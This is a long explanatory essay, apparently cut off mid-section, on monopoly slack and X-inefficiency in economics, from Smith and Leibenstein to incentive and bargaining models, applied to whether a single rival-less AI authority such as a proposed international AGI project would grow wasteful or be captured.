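# Monopoly slack and X-inefficiency as evidence on how an AI authority without rivals would change

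## What are slack and X-inefficiency, and why do they bear on an AI authority?

X-inefficiency is the gap between what an organization produces and what it could produce from the same inputs. The economist Harvey Leibenstein coined the term in 1966. Economists have applied it mostly to private monopolies, regulated utilities, and state-owned enterprises, which face little competition. A related term, organizational slack, covers the resources an organization holds or pays out beyond what it needs to keep running. Both ideas are part of an old dispute over whether an organization without rivals merely charges too much or also becomes careless in its work. The dispute now bears on AI policy because some writers have proposed putting the most advanced AI under a single body with no competitor.

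### A ferry without a rival

Suppose one woman owns the only ferry across a river. Each crossing costs her $10, including fuel, wages, upkeep and an ordinary return on the money she has invested. If other boats competed with hers, the fare would settle near $10 and 1,000 people would cross each week. Without competitors, she charges $11, but no more, because people would then drive round by the bridge. At $11, 100 of the 1,000 stay at home, and the 900 who still cross pay a total of $900 a week more than they would under competition.

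That $900 is a rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a person or firm in its present activity. It is a transfer from the passengers, not a loss to the community as a whole. The community loses from the hundred crossings that no longer happen. Those people valued a crossing at perhaps $10.50 on average and would have cost $10 each to carry, so the community forgoes about $50 a week. Economists call this allocative inefficiency. It arises because prices and quantities are wrong, even if every firm produces at lowest cost.

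Now suppose she grows careless. She leaves the engine untuned, so it burns too much fuel, and she keeps a deckhand the boat doesn't need. Together these add 50 cents to the cost of each crossing. She also pays the crew above the going rate to avoid arguments, which adds another 20 cents. Over 900 crossings a week, the extra fuel and the idle deckhand waste $450, nine times the allocative loss. This waste is X-inefficiency, which the New Zealand Initiative's *'X' is for x-efficiency* (2014) describes as a forgone chance to raise profits, wages or both. The extra pay, $180 a week, is slack but not X-inefficiency, because the crew receives the money and the number of crossings doesn't fall. A spare engine in the shed would also be slack, but it would be useful if the first engine failed.

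The nine-to-one ratio comes from invented numbers, but the loss from waste is larger because waste adds to the cost of every crossing, while a high price does harm only through the sales it prevents. Even with this waste, she clears $270 a week above an ordinary return, so nothing forces her to look at the engine.

Her productivity, meaning output per unit of input, has fallen. One can measure it per hour worked (labor productivity) or per unit of all inputs combined (total factor productivity). To judge whether the figure is low, one has to compare it with that of a similar organization, such as the ferry on the next river. If hers were the only ferry in the world, there would be little to compare it with except her own past record.

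Drift is change in performance or aims that accumulates over time without anyone deciding on it. Her performance would be drifting if her cost rose from $10 to $10.70 this year, $10.80 the next, and so on until the fare no longer covered it. If her cost rose to $10.70 and stayed there for thirty years, that would be a one-off fall in performance. An inspector who compared her with another ferry on a single day could not tell which was happening.

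Suppose a second ferry starts up. Average cost on the river may fall because passengers leave the careless ferry and it closes, which is a selection effect, or because its owner tunes the engine, which is a pressure effect. Both effects may fail to appear if the owner expects the county to cover her losses (a soft budget constraint). She may also put her effort into persuading the county to refuse the newcomer a license. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending effort or money to obtain or keep a rent rather than to produce anything.

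### From Smith's farmers to Leibenstein's X

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith complained that the English East India Company's customers paid both for its monopoly profits and for the "extraordinary waste" from fraud and abuse in its management. He blamed the waste on the company's size, and the monopoly for making everyone else pay for it. RPI Europe's *Adam Smith on Monopolies and De-Monopolisation* cites a broader remark from his discussion of farmers near a town, whom high transport costs shelter from distant competitors. Smith wrote that monopoly is "a great enemy to good management", because good management becomes universal only where free competition forces everybody to adopt it in self-defense.

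In 1935 the British economist John Hicks suggested a motive for slack, writing that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." He observed that a monopolist's profit often varies little near the most profitable output. For example, suppose a firm with a unit cost of $10 sells 500 units at its best price of $15, and sells 100 more for each dollar it cuts from the price or 100 fewer for each dollar it adds. It earns $2,500 at $15 and $2,400 at either $14 or $16, so a manager who misses the best price by a dollar gives up 4 percent of profit. Hicks thought people in monopolistic positions would probably not find the gain worth the extra effort.

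The argument behind Hicks's famous line supports less than people often assume. Because the profit curve is flat at the top, small pricing errors there barely reduce profit, but a dollar of wasted fuel still reduces it by a full dollar. Alchian and Kessel (1962) pointed out in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Pecuniary Gain* that Hicks's conclusion does not follow from the theory in his paper, because a monopolist whose owners care only about wealth should pursue profit as keenly as any other firm.

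Alchian and Kessel assumed that people want ease, prestige and agreeable colleagues as well as money, and then asked what these cost. A monopoly that the state licenses, or merely watches, cannot safely look too profitable. Comfort costs its managers almost nothing when it uses up profit the firm could not have kept, so they take their gains as lavish offices and short hours. Alchian and Kessel did not call this inefficiency, because they saw it as a sensible choice by people who could not take the gain in cash. They also gave the standard objection to the idea that monopolists become complacent, which is that where capital markets are free, whoever can run a monopoly most profitably will buy control of it. That objection has force for a company whose shares are for sale, but much less for a body that nobody can buy.

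Richard Cyert and James March gave the word "slack" its technical meaning. Their book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) treats a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others, each of whom needs some payment to stay. Slack is the firm's resources beyond what these payments require. The management researcher Osamu Suzuki considers this perhaps the most neutral definition available. Slack includes dividends above what shareholders require and wages above what workers need to stay.

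Cyert and March thought slack useful because it steadies an organization and helps it adapt. Bradley (2010), in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments*, distinguished a line of work in which slack lets bad strategies and structures survive from another in which it supports cooperation and experiments and cushions shocks. The empirical results are mixed, though researchers have partly reconciled them by fitting a curve instead of a straight line, so that the effect of more slack depends on how much an organization already has. Slack is also hard to measure. *Modeling Organizational Slack*, which tested a model on 30 computer firms, describes the concept as ambiguous both in theory and in use. Evidence that a monopoly has a lot of slack is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it performs badly.

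Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that economists had concentrated on allocative inefficiency when X-inefficiency, the failure to get as much output as possible from given inputs, caused larger losses. *This Week's Citation Classic*, his later note on the article, put X-inefficiency at up to 30 times allocative inefficiency in some cases. The conventional theory of the firm left no room for X-inefficiency because it assumed that a given set of inputs yields a given output. Leibenstein argued that output can vary because hiring an hour of labor doesn't fix how much work gets done in it, and managers only partly know their own production methods. Where competition is light, he wrote, many people will give up some effort in exchange for less pressure and better relations with those around them.

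Leibenstein explained in *X-Efficiency* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, that he chose the letter X as a placeholder because no existing term covered all the sources of the loss. He rejected "technical inefficiency" because he saw nothing technical about the largest of them.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) had sent productivity missions to factories in developing countries, where advisers rearranged the work and output rose. When some of them returned to firms in India and Pakistan after a year or more, they found the old methods in use again. Leibenstein inferred that the managers had the knowledge but not enough motive to keep applying it. This resembles drift, since the firms changed over time and probably nobody decided that they should. But they returned to their old methods with no sign of further decline, and Leibenstein did not report that they were monopolies.

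Many economists reacted heatedly to Leibenstein's article because it attacked a basic assumption of economics, that firms minimize their costs. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, recounts a "firestorm of criticism" led by George Stigler, who was protective of classical price theory and mostly won over the profession with a mixture of brilliance and bluster. Perelman thinks Leibenstein had good answers and deserved a better reception.

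### A single authority over advanced AI

A monopoly AI authority would be a body, run by people, AI systems or both, that controls the most capable AI and has no competitor able to replace it. No such body exists. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) places OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the frontier, with open-source developers such as Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen about six months behind.

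Scholars disagree about whether the market will stay that way. A natural monopoly arises when one firm can serve a market more cheaply than two could, or C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a quantity and Q₁ and Q₂ are the quantities that two separate firms would produce. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has features of a natural monopoly, because training a leading model costs a great deal while answering one more question costs little, and because a company with more users collects more data to improve its model. Goldstein and Salib reply that followers can match a leading model half a year later for a fraction of the price, and that progress now depends less on user data than on well-built virtual environments in which models learn by trial. Their argument depends on imitation staying cheap, which they expect but cannot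 guarantee. It also covers only general-purpose models, not chips or cloud computing.

Either way, the argument is about what a market would do if left alone. Governments can create a monopoly where the market would not, and Alchian and Kessel, following Stigler among others, thought that monopolies in general were created by the state.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a fairly concrete plan for an AI authority without rivals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. MacAskill wants the project to have "at least a short-term monopoly" on developing it, mainly because a developer without close competitors could slow down or pause for some months while AI progress was at its fastest. It could also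 favor the less dangerous uses of AI and more easily protect the trained models from theft.

The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would forbid frontier training outside the project, and the draft treaty requires the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations. The project would contract the work out to one or more companies. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main proposal, the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members as well. These include when to deploy a model and what limits to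 put on its "model spec", the document that describes how the AI should behave.

This is a mild version of a monopoly AI authority, because countries that stayed out might still compete and the treaty's terms are interim, with definitive arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. MacAskill is also tentative about the proposal. He lists bureaucracy, incompetence, reduced innovation and the concentration of power among its dangers. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same text, he says he has become more hesitant since writing it. He now gives more weight to the chance that AI progress will be less explosive than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe.

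MacAskill's list of dangers mixes the question of whether such a body would stay competent with the question of whether it would keep its aims. Staying competent means continuing to find errors, adopt better methods and get good results from its enormous resources. The two questions need separate answers because an organization can fail in one way without failing in the other. A ferry owner may burn too much fuel but still run the boat to suit the passengers, or may run it efficiently on a timetable that suits only the crew. The second case is capture, in which an organization comes to be run for the benefit of insiders or of those it ought to serve or regulate impartially. MacAskill's most specific safeguards, which include shutdown switches held by every founding member and encrypted model files split among them, protect mainly against one country seizing the project. They would do little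 to expose a project that had become slow or careless.

Economists can measure costs and output, so the research on X-inefficiency is mostly evidence about an organization's competence. The closest it comes to evidence about aims is in findings on who receives the slack, because an organization that pays some members of its coalition more and more may also be changing whom it works for.

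## Why would an organization without rivals get worse?

A monopoly's waste reduces its profit, so it is odd that whoever would receive that profit tolerates the waste. In *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor*, a paper written in 1983 and published later, Farrell observed that most economists react to the idea of a slack monopoly with "distress and puzzlement". He thought that coining terms such as X-inefficiency only avoided the problem. Economists have offered several explanations, each relying on an assumption that holds for some organizations but not others.

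### Effort that the owner cannot see

The simplest explanation is that managers dislike effort. Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that effort stands for any service a manager finds personally burdensome to provide, at least beyond some base level. That would include closing a friend's department as well as working long hours.

This explanation is enough to account for the ferry owner who left her engine untuned. She is her own boss, and she would rather lose the money than spend a day tuning the engine. A ferry owner with competitors might feel the same way but would have no monopoly profit to give up for an easier life.

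In most large organizations, the owner and the manager are different people. The manager's dislike of effort matters mainly because the owner cannot see how hard he works. If she could, she would require a certain level of effort in his contract.

Hidden effort does no harm in some conditions. If luck plays no part in results, a poor result proves that the manager slacked. If some results are so bad that only a slacker could produce them, the owner can pay a fixed wage and punish those results severely. If the manager doesn't mind risk, the owner can "sell the enterprise" to him (Stole 1993, *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*), and he then keeps every extra dollar he earns. So hidden effort explains the harm only when luck can obscure how hard the manager worked and the manager dislikes risk.

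Where both hold, the owner faces a trade-off. A fixed salary gives the manager no reason to go beyond the base level of effort. Pay that follows results gives him a reason, but it also makes him bear the luck, and he will want compensation for that. Holmström works this out for a linear contract, in which the manager receives a fixed sum plus a share α of output. The best share is

α = 1 / (1 + r × c″ × σ²)

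Here σ² is the variance of the luck in measured output, r is the strength of the manager's dislike of risk, and c″ is how quickly the burden of each further unit of effort rises. Setting k = r × c″ gives α = 1 / (1 + k × σ²). A share of α = 1 would give the manager the full value of his extra work, and he would work as hard as if he owned the firm. The more luck there is in measured output, the smaller his share should be, and the less he will work.

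Nothing in the formula mentions competition, and owners of competitive firms can't see effort either. What competition may change is σ².

### The missing yardstick

Suppose a manager's output is the sum of his effort, a common shock and a private shock. The common shock, such as a change in fuel prices, affects every firm in the industry and has a variance of 9. The private shock, such as a breakdown, affects only his firm and has a variance of 1. The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to 10. An owner with no other firm to compare with has to judge the manager's effort from output that includes all of this noise. With k = 0.5, the manager's best share is 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 10), or about 0.17.

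Suppose the owner can also see the output of one rival, which is subject to the same common shock and to its own private shock, also of variance 1. If the rival has an unexpectedly good year, the common shock was probably favorable, so the owner should give her own manager less credit for a good year. The best correction subtracts nine-tenths of the difference between the rival's actual and expected output, because the common shock accounts for nine-tenths of the variance in the rival's output. The remaining noise has a variance of 10 − 9²/10 = 1.9, and the manager's share rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 1.9), or 0.51.

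| Comparable firms the owner can observe | Variance of the remaining noise | Manager's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.17 |
| One | 1.9 | 0.51 |
| Two | 1.47 | 0.58 |
| Very many | 1 | 0.67 |

In this model the manager works until the burden of a further unit of effort equals his share of what it produces. If c″ is constant, his effort therefore triples when the first rival appears, and so does the gain from that effort, net of the burden of the work and the risk. The lone firm achieves a sixth of the gain possible if effort were visible. A firm with one rival achieves about half, and further rivals add much less.

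The rival in this calculation serves only as a yardstick and takes no customers. A ferry on another river would work just as well if fuel prices and weather affected both boats alike, and regulators use the same idea when they compare regional monopolies. A direct competitor would be useless as a yardstick if its luck had nothing in common with the firm's own. The firm's past record is a poor substitute if the common shock is new each year, because last year's output then gives no information about this year's luck. In 1979, Holmström and Steven Shavell each published the general rule that an additional measure improves the contract if and only if it carries additional information about what the manager did.

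Farrell's example applies the idea to the search for better methods. A firm can use either of two techniques, each with a 50 percent chance of being cheap. The manager can pick one blindly, or he can take the trouble to test one and switch to the other if it isn't cheap, which raises his chance of low costs to 75 percent. The shareholders cannot see whether he tested anything.

A manager who would accept pay of 1 to choose blindly needs 1.65 to take the trouble to test first. A monopoly has to pay more because it can only base pay on costs, and a manager who tests may still be unlucky and end up with high costs. By Farrell's formula, it must offer 2.72 if costs turn out low and 0.37 if they turn out high, or about 2.13 on average.

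When two firms choose between the same techniques, a manager who tests them will find a cheap one if it exists, so he can never end up with high costs while his rival has low ones. The shareholders can therefore threaten a ruinous penalty for that outcome, which a manager who tests will never suffer, and otherwise pay him a flat 1.65.

Suppose low costs are worth 4 in extra profit and testing raises the chance of low costs by a quarter, so that testing brings in 1 on average. To get the manager to test, shareholders must pay an extra 0.65 if the firm has a rival and 1.13 if it does not. A monopoly's shareholders want profit as much as any others do, but testing would cost them more than it brings in. They will sensibly let the manager choose a technique without testing, and the firm will sometimes use an expensive one when a cheap one was available.

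The gap widens when good techniques are rare. If each technique has only a 10 percent chance of being cheap, and testing is more troublesome, the monopoly pays a diligent manager an average of more than 4,000, compared with 2.72 when there is a rival. The absurd size of that figure depends on how Farrell models the manager's dislike of risk, but the direction is reasonable, because when most honest searches fail, a failure is poor evidence that the manager didn't search. Having no rival for comparison should therefore harm exploratory work more than routine work.

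Farrell's result holds only if the two managers don't collude. He also suspected that in a richer model a whole industry could settle into not searching, since no firm would then make the others look bad.

A manager can also learn from a rival what is possible. *Why do firms choose to be inefficient?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that information is easier to get locally than from afar, and that managers without competitors feel little pressure to look for new methods. If so, a monopoly's manager may not know that a better method exists, and better incentive pay would help only by making him look for one. The essay also attributes inefficiency to the diminishing value of money to managers.

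Some evidence suggests that competition ties pay more closely to results. The pound's sudden rise in 1996 changed competition more in some British industries than in others, depending on how open they were to trade. Cuñat (2005), in *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?*, compared pay across these industries before and after the rise. Where competition increased, pay became more sensitive to performance, especially for executives. The yardstick model predicts this, but the stronger pound did not give British owners any new firms to observe. Perhaps they had more to gain from lower costs.

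Stronger incentives are also not always better. Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer and measured them daily. Some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. When a job combines something easy to measure, such as sales, with something hard to measure, such as reputation, rewarding the first draws effort away from the second. If the second cannot be measured at all and the two compete for the same hours, the best contract rewards neither. Comparing colleagues can also harm cooperation. A monopoly that pays flat salaries may therefore be doing the best it can with poor information about its employees' work.

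### Insiders who bargain over the surplus

In *Mining Surplus*, Greenwood and Weiss (2018) try to explain why labor productivity in Canadian iron ore mining rose by 68 percent after Brazilian ore entered the market, even though the mines had neither adopted new technology nor closed their worst pits. They start from the fact that an owner cannot simply keep the profit if the workers can stop production.

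In the model, a monopoly mining firm bargains with one union. Workers value wages and an easy pace at work. The union values its members' well-being and the number of members. The two sides agree on the wages, effort, staffing, equipment and materials that maximize the firm's profit multiplied by the union's welfare, a standard way to model a bargain between equals who both get nothing if talks fail. The union takes its share of the monopoly profit as higher pay, an easier pace and more jobs. When competition shrinks the profit, the union gets less of each.

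This answers the objection that the two sides are passing up gains they could share. Neither could do better without hurting the other, so the arrangement is efficient for them, but at the expense of the rest of the economy. In the ferry example's terms, the extra pay is only slack, while employing unneeded workers is both slack and X-inefficiency.

Greenwood and Weiss set seven of the model's parameters to match eight facts about the Canadian industry. The model reproduces the 68 percent rise in productivity and gives a 46 percent fall in employment, compared with an actual fall of 45 percent. This close match is weak evidence because the model has nearly as many adjustable parameters as facts to match. Stronger evidence is that when they removed the union and refitted the model, productivity rose by only 3 percent. A version in which the firm and the union bargain over wages and effort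 but the firm chooses how many people to hire did as well as the original, with a productivity rise of 70 percent. When the union could dictate wages and effort, productivity rose by 57 percent, but output fell far too much and wages didn't fall at all.

Two features of the fitted model limit what one can conclude from it. First, doubling the number of workers at the same effort raises the labor the mine gets by less than 4 percent. Effort per worker rises by only about 2 percent, so nearly all of the gain comes from shedding workers the mine hardly needed. Second, the version without a union assumes that the firm can specify effort exactly, so its failure to explain the facts is not evidence against explanations in which effort is hidden from the firm.

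In the model, the union's aims also differ from those of its members. After the crisis, the union would give up 39 percent of each member's wages and rest to restore its old headcount, although individual members don't care about its size. So the party that captures the surplus may pursue aims that the people it represents don't share.

Bridgman (2015), in *Competition, work rules and productivity*, explains wasteful staffing without assuming that workers want rest. In his model, the union wants all its members employed and, once they are, the highest possible wage. A higher wage normally makes the firm hire fewer people, so the union uses work rules to force the firm to pay for a fixed number of idle hours. In the unconstrained monopoly, wages for idle hours take up the entire monopoly profit, and the idle share of paid hours equals the firm's profit margin as a share of the price. For example,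 if a 1 percent rise in price would lose the firm 4 percent of its sales, that margin is a quarter, and a quarter of paid hours are idle.

Bridgman assumes that the union can dictate terms, so his figure is an upper limit. The practice is fairly common. American railroads employed firemen on diesel trains, which had no fire to tend, and in the late 1970s Australian breweries still employed men to clean up after horses, decades after the breweries had stopped using horses.

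### When failure threatens nobody

A firm that just breaks even must close if its costs rise, but a monopoly such as the ferry can stay in business until waste uses up its monopoly profit. This explanation assumes that the manager would lose something if the organization failed, and that no owner or regulator is willing to remove him sooner. The threat of closure also disappears, with or without rivals, when the organization can expect someone else to cover its losses (a soft budget constraint).

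Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, showed that competition has two opposing effects on how hard a manager works. It makes liquidation more likely, so the manager works harder to save his job. It also lowers profits, which may make it less worthwhile for the owner to pay for hard work.

In this made-up example, competition makes slacking riskier for a manager but also makes his hard work less valuable to the owner. The manager will work hard only if he gains at least 10 by it, and his job is worth 30 to him. In a monopoly his job is safe, so the owner would have to offer a bonus of 10, and she won't if hard work brings her only 8. When a rival enters, slacking adds 20 percentage points to the chance of liquidation, an expected loss of 6 for the manager, so a bonus of 4 is enough. If hard work still brings the owner 6, she pays the bonus. After many more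 rivals enter, slacking adds 25 points, and a bonus of 2.50 would be enough. But if margins are then so thin that hard work brings her only 1, she stops paying and the manager slacks again. The discussion-paper version of *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* describes an example with this shape, in which effort may rise as competitors join a monopoly but eventually falls when competition becomes too intense.

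### Why competition can also increase slack

Economists' models differ even on whether competition reduces slack. *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (Hart, 1983) is the classic argument that it does. Suppose a manager must show a profit of $1 a unit. If the price is $10 and he could produce for $8, he can let costs rise to $9, which gives him $1 of slack. If his attainable cost falls to $7 and nothing else changes, his slack doubles to $2. But if costs fall for the whole industry, competitors who maximize profit will expand and push the price down, perhaps to $9.20. He must then keep his costs to $8.20, which leaves him $1.20 of slack instead of $2. Hart concluded that average slack is lower under competition than in a monopoly run by the same kind of manager.

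Managers in Hart's model care only about reaching a certain minimum income. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, assumed instead that managers respond more to money, and found that competition can make the incentive problem worse. He concluded from this reversal of Hart's result that economists did not yet understand precisely how competition affects incentives.

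Later work found other ways competition can increase slack. In *Competition, Managerial Slack, and Corporate Governance* (Golan, Parlour and Rajan, 2015), competition makes it harder to infer from a firm's output what its manager did, which raises the cost of inducing effort. In the yardstick calculation, observing a rival removed 8.1 of the 10 units of noise. If the rival's unpredictable moves added more than 8.1 units of new noise that the owner couldn't filter out, she would know less about her manager than before the rival arrived. Golan and colleagues also warn that a firm's value can rise while its slack rises, so a study that measures only value may miss the change. *Competition, Quality and Managerial Slack*, a working paper, concludes that slack increases if competition raises the probability of failure, which is contrary to Schmidt's liquidation effect.

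These results make the case against monopoly weaker than the usual story of the lazy monopolist suggests, but they don't reverse it. For an organization with no rivals, the effect of the first rival matters most. In both the yardstick calculation and Schmidt's example, the first few rivals are the most likely to help, and the harm in Schmidt's example comes from having too many. Scharfstein's result is a more serious obstacle to the case because it depends on what managers want, which may differ between organizations.

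### From a lower level to a continuing decline

All these models compare one settled state with another. By themselves, they can explain why an organization performs worse without rivals, but not why it would keep getting worse over time. A continuing decline needs a cause that repeats or grows.

Repeating Farrell's example every year produces a widening gap in costs. Suppose that each year brings a new pair of techniques, that adopting a cheap one permanently cuts costs by 2 percent, and that a firm which misses it cannot copy it later. A firm that tests finds a cheap technique in three years out of four, while one that chooses blindly finds one in two years out of four. After 30 years, the second firm's costs would be about 16 percent higher than the first's. They would still have fallen over that time, so the second firm's own records would show steady progress.

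The bargaining models predict drift if the surplus grows. In Bridgman's model, when customers are not very sensitive to price, the union accepts a new technology only if it can also impose more idle hours. Part of the gain from each advance then goes to paying for idle time. Insiders cannot take more than the organization earns, but better technology keeps raising that limit.

The tire industry of Akron, Ohio, suggests how such a decline might look. A union formed there in 1935, when value added per hour was 74 percent higher in Ohio than in the rest of the American industry. According to figures from a 1954 study by Sobel, reproduced by Greenwood and Weiss, the lead fell to 51 percent in 1937 and 17 percent in 1939, and by 1947 Ohio was 8 percent behind. Measured in pounds of rubber per hour, the relative decline over the twelve years was about half as large. The decline was gradual, as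 drift would be. But Akron's tire makers were not a monopoly, and they were moving production elsewhere to avoid the union. That move also weakened the advantages of having the industry in one place.

### The causes and what each one needs

1. **Dislike of effort.** The people in charge must have private interests that differ from the organization's, and the organization must earn a rent that can pay for their ease.
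2. **Hidden effort.** Luck must blur the results, and the manager must dislike risk too much to take over the enterprise himself.
3. **No yardstick.** Much of the luck must be of a kind that comparable organizations would share, and there must be no such organization to observe.
4. **Bargaining over the surplus.** Insiders must be able to disrupt the work, and must want something that uses up resources, such as an easier pace or more jobs.
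5. **No threat of failure.** The organization must be able to survive its own waste, through its rent or someone else's money, and nobody must be willing to remove its managers sooner.

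## Is the waste real, and how large is it?

Before 1966, economists had mostly measured allocative inefficiency and found very little of it. Arnold Harberger put the cost of monopoly at 0.07 percent of US national product in 1929, and David Schwartzman's figure for 1954 was 0.01 percent. Estimates of the harm from tariffs in Europe and Latin America were all 1 percent or less. The one large estimate, 9 to 15 percent for reallocating labor and capital in Chile, relied on Harberger's guesses at upper limits instead of data. Leibenstein, who collected these figures, remarked that in nearly every case a month of ordinary growth would make up the loss.

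### Why a little waste outweighs a high price

To check that the small figures were no accident, Leibenstein worked an example with deliberately large numbers. He assumed that half of national output comes from monopolized industries, where prices are 20 percent too high, and that the elasticity of demand is 1.5, so a 1 percent rise in price cuts sales by 1.5 percent. Sales are then 30 percent too low. As with the ferry, each lost sale costs the community half the overcharge on average, here 10 percent of the price. The loss is ½ × 20% × 30%, or 3 percent of those industries' output, which is 1.5 percent of national output.

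If costs in the same industries are 10 percent higher than necessary, an assumption Leibenstein did not make, the waste affects every unit they produce. The loss is then roughly a tenth of half of national output, or 5 percent.

The loss from misallocation is ½ × s × e × p², where s is the monopolized share of output, e the elasticity and p the excess in price. Because p is squared, a modest overcharge causes very little loss from misallocation, and Leibenstein cited estimates that monopoly prices were only about 8 percent above competitive ones. The loss from waste is s × w, where w is the excess in cost.

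| Excess in price | Loss from misallocation | Loss if costs are 10 percent too high | Excess in cost that would make the two losses equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | about 5% | 3% |
| 8% | 0.24% | about 5% | about 0.5% |

Leibenstein's own example of waste was more cautious. If a third of industries were monopolies and their costs were 0.3 percent too high, the waste would equal 0.1 percent of national output, about as much as a typical estimate of misallocation. He found it easy to imagine managers saving that much if they had to. The calculation shows that even a little waste would matter, but it assumes the waste exists. He turned to reports from factories for evidence that it did.

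### What visitors to factories found

Leibenstein's main table came from the ILO's productivity missions. The advisers moved machines, improved the flow of materials or tied pay to results, generally without new capital. The table gives a single figure for each of 26 factories or operations, and 16 of them cut labor per unit of output by more than 25 percent. The labor needed fell by half for chair assembly in Burma, by a third for saucepan polishing in Thailand, and by 9 percent for furniture making in Malaya.

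Total costs fall by less than the table's figures, which cover labor and, for most entries, plant and equipment, but not materials. If labor makes up 30 percent of the cost of a saucepan, saving a third of the labor lowers the total cost by a tenth. The same saving in polishing alone lowers it by less, because polishing is only one step in making a saucepan.

Leibenstein also described two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For many years, labor productivity in one was nearly double that in the other. Then new managers took over the worse refinery and began to improve it rapidly with the same workers. Location and workers' skills can hardly explain the gap, though a difference in machinery might explain part of it. The worse refinery's productivity seems to have been stuck at a low level rather than drifting.

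The steel plant at Horndal in Sweden is harder to interpret. Its owners made no new investment and kept maintenance to a minimum, yet output per hour of work rose by 2 percent a year. Leibenstein took this as a sign that the plant had been working below its potential. But the workers may instead have been learning from practice, in which case there had been no slack to remove.

The Pakistani firms that went back to their old methods also fell back to their old productivity. The savings could be large. In three Pakistani textile mills, an advisory mission saved about 20 times its own cost within a year. The advisers also regretted that managers who had seen a new technique raise output in one part of a plant did not extend it to the others.

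Leibenstein admitted that "representativeness has not been established" and that his cases might be entirely atypical. They also included furniture makers and orange growers, who were probably not monopolists. His cases are therefore decent evidence that many firms could do better, but weak evidence that they underperformed because they lacked rivals. Later studies of firms whose competition suddenly changed test that explanation more directly.

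### Is it waste if somebody enjoys it?

Stigler answered Leibenstein in a 1976 article, *The Xistence of X-Efficiency*. He argued that the supposed waste consists of leisure, rents and unmeasured inputs, all of which somebody values. Suppose the ferry's unneeded deckhand is the owner's nephew, and she likes having him aboard. On Stigler's view, the boat produces both crossings and the pleasure she takes in his company, so an economist who counts only the crossings will wrongly call it inefficient. Where nobody benefits, Stigler attributed the loss to ignorance and mistakes, which he thought required no new concept. Peped's *What is X efficiency?* (2016) endorses his advice to look for differences in information and problems of contracting before blaming waste, as the hidden-effort models do.

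Leibenstein replied in *X-Inefficiency Xists* (1978) by pointing again to incomplete labor contracts, discretion over effort, and the fact that people don't always maximize anything. He denied that missing information or error was the main cause. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *X-inefficiency is an underrated idea* (2021) reprints, he describes a person as compromising between how he would like to behave and how he feels he ought to. If so, a manager who takes it easy partly disapproves of doing so, and his slack is not simply leisure he is happy to have chosen.

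Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, judged that Stigler and Leibenstein largely talked at cross purposes. Part of their quarrel was about definitions. If leisure counts as output, slacking can never count as inefficiency.

But some of it can be observed by checking who is worse off after output rises. If the workers' ease was worth more to them than the lost output was worth to the firm, no deal could have left both sides better off, and somebody must lose when output rises. If there was waste, wages can rise enough to compensate the workers for any extra effort while profits also rise. Leibenstein called this "mutual gain" and thought that firms and workers could miss it because of a prisoner's dilemma, in which the firm gains by paying as little as it can and the workers gain by taking it easy, whatever the other side does. Custom usually keeps the two sides somewhere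 between the worst outcome and the best.

Leibenstein (1980), in *Microeconomics and the X-Efficiency Theory*, retells Eleanor Dulles's account of a New York hairnet factory around 1920. She worked out a scheme under which workers who produced 50 percent more could earn 30 to 40 percent more. At those rates, the labor cost of a hairnet falls by 7 to 13 percent. The workers took to the scheme, and the good ones were soon earning $16 a week or more. Owner and workers both seem to have gained, so the workers probably valued the earlier slow pace at less than the output lost to it. Stigler could answer that this was a case of ignorance, because nobody had thought of the scheme before. The slower workers may also have been worse off under it.

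Working hours provide a cleaner test. In experiments during and after the First World War, total output often rose when factories shortened the working day, for example from ten hours to eight. Workers on long days had also lost a disproportionate amount of time to absences and accidents. The longer day left workers with less leisure and owners with less output, so nobody benefited from the loss. Firms could have discovered this themselves, but governments sponsored most of the research, under the pressure of war.

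In that case the explanation could be ignorance but not leisure. The Pakistani firms are the reverse, since their managers already knew the better methods but somebody may well have found the old ways more comfortable. Stigler could explain each case differently, which makes his position hard to refute. Leibenstein's best reply is in his later note on the article, where he recalls that managers often ignored "apparently costless" improvements. Those improvements may not have been costless, since an adviser who stays a few months may not see the quarrels that a change would cause.

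### Measuring the distance to the best

Stigler's claim about unmeasured inputs is easier to test, because economists can measure the inputs and see whether the gap shrinks. They now do this with data on many similar organizations. They work out the best performance in the group, called the frontier, and score each organization from 0 to 1 by how close it comes.

One method, data envelopment analysis, builds the frontier from the best performers. Suppose three ferries each provide 1,000 crossings a week. The first uses 40 hours of labor and 120 gallons of fuel, and the second uses 80 hours and 40 gallons. An even mix of the two ways of working would use 60 hours and 80 gallons. The third ferry uses 75 hours and 100 gallons, so it could provide the same crossings with four-fifths of each, which gives it a score of 0.8. Equivalently, if output rises in proportion to inputs, it could provide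 25 percent more crossings with the labor and fuel it already uses.

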